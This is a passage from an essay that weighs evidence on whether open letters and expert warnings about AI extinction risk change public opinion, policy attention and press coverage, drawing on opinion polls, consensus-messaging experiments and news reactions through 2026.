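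The experiments measured online panelists' opinions just after one short exposure. They didn't measure what people chose to read or campaign about afterwards, and someone who rates both dangers as serious may still talk about only one of them.

We can also learn little about institutions from the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether warnings of catastrophe shift funding and regulators' attention. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that they do. It notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, whereas Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in 2023. This shows that policymakers added a risk, but not that they dropped an old one, and the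 AI Act she was promoting in that speech mostly deals with present harms.

### Whether a list of experts changes minds

No controlled experiment seems to have had people read one of these AI letters with and without its signatures. The nearest evidence on AI is a 2024 poll by the research group AI Impacts, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The argument from expert opinion was the least persuasive, behind even a control argument about AI making music.

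A reader offered a good explanation in a comment. The argument included the claim that experts put the risk at around 5%, but the participants' average estimate was 24% and their median 11%, so many of them had reason to become less worried. The extinction statement contained no figure, so it could not have had this effect. The pollsters called the poll "small and scrappy".

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more public awareness of existential risks, came closer to testing coverage of a letter. In April 2023 it showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news items, including a CNN interview in which Stuart Russell argued for pausing AI experiments and a CNBC interview with Gary Marcus on the same theme. Viewers' average estimate of the extinction risk rose by about nine percentage points after either interview. On a scale from 0 to 10, their concern rose by 1.5 points for Russell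 and 1.3 for Marcus.

These gains are probably overstated. There was no control group, each item had only 50 viewers, and participants answered the same questions just before and just after viewing, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped for. The group also found that the share of people who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing anything had risen from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April. It reported this as 178% growth, but the increase is 78%. ChatGPT, the pause letter and chance could each explain part of the increase.

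The best evidence on how people respond to hearing that experts agree comes from other topics. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Telling people once that scientists agree raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation. It raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12 standard deviations, which would move the average participant from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

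In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the effect of a signed petition in a climate experiment with 2,167 Americans. They told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and those participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. Others saw the Oregon petition, with its 31,000 signatories, and their estimates fell by about nine points. Among people who saw both, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

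An impressive list can therefore change what readers think experts believe, even when it is misleading, and a rival list can undo the change. This probably applies to AI too, where BCS organised a counter-letter in 2023 and news reports routinely mention that LeCun has not signed. AI has no equivalent of the 97% figure, which came from studies of the whole field. The nearest is a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as extinction, which readers can find alarming or reassuring.

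The danger that a letter names may matter as much as who signs it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. This suggests that the 22-word statement, though it made headlines, was poorly suited to a popular campaign. The test was meant to find what would mobilise people politically, so it doesn't show which warnings they believed.

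### Too many letters

Some journalists sounded tired of joint warnings almost from the start. On the day of the extinction statement, two months after the pause letter, Goudarzi (2023) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that industry professionals had issued "yet another warning", and the Los Angeles Times wrote that experts had come together "again". Popular Science suspected "more of the same hype", and PC Gamer ran the joking headline *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*.

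CNN (2023) complained in its media newsletter that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline", and that some hadn't put a story about it on their homepages. The newsletter compared this to the early days of the pandemic. Within weeks, *Nature*'s editors made the opposite complaint. In an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes, they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a danger they thought was already distracting people.

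In June 2024 Axios gave an economic explanation for the weariness. It wrote that the pause letter had "won wide news coverage, but there was no pause", because companies and investors had already committed tens of billions of dollars and signatures alone would not change their course. But Axios thought that disappointment with social media had made the public more willing to question AI companies. By 2026 open letters were familiar enough for someone to publish a parody, an "Open Letter on Open Letters".

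Yet the staff letter that July got wide coverage. Its format was not new, but its signatories were building the systems they were worried about, and it came a week after OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in. Two months later Axios, which had dismissed open letters in 2024, gave the 22-author paper a long, careful report. Journalists seem to lose interest in a warning when the same people repeat it and nothing has happened since, but a great deal had happened by the summer of 2026.
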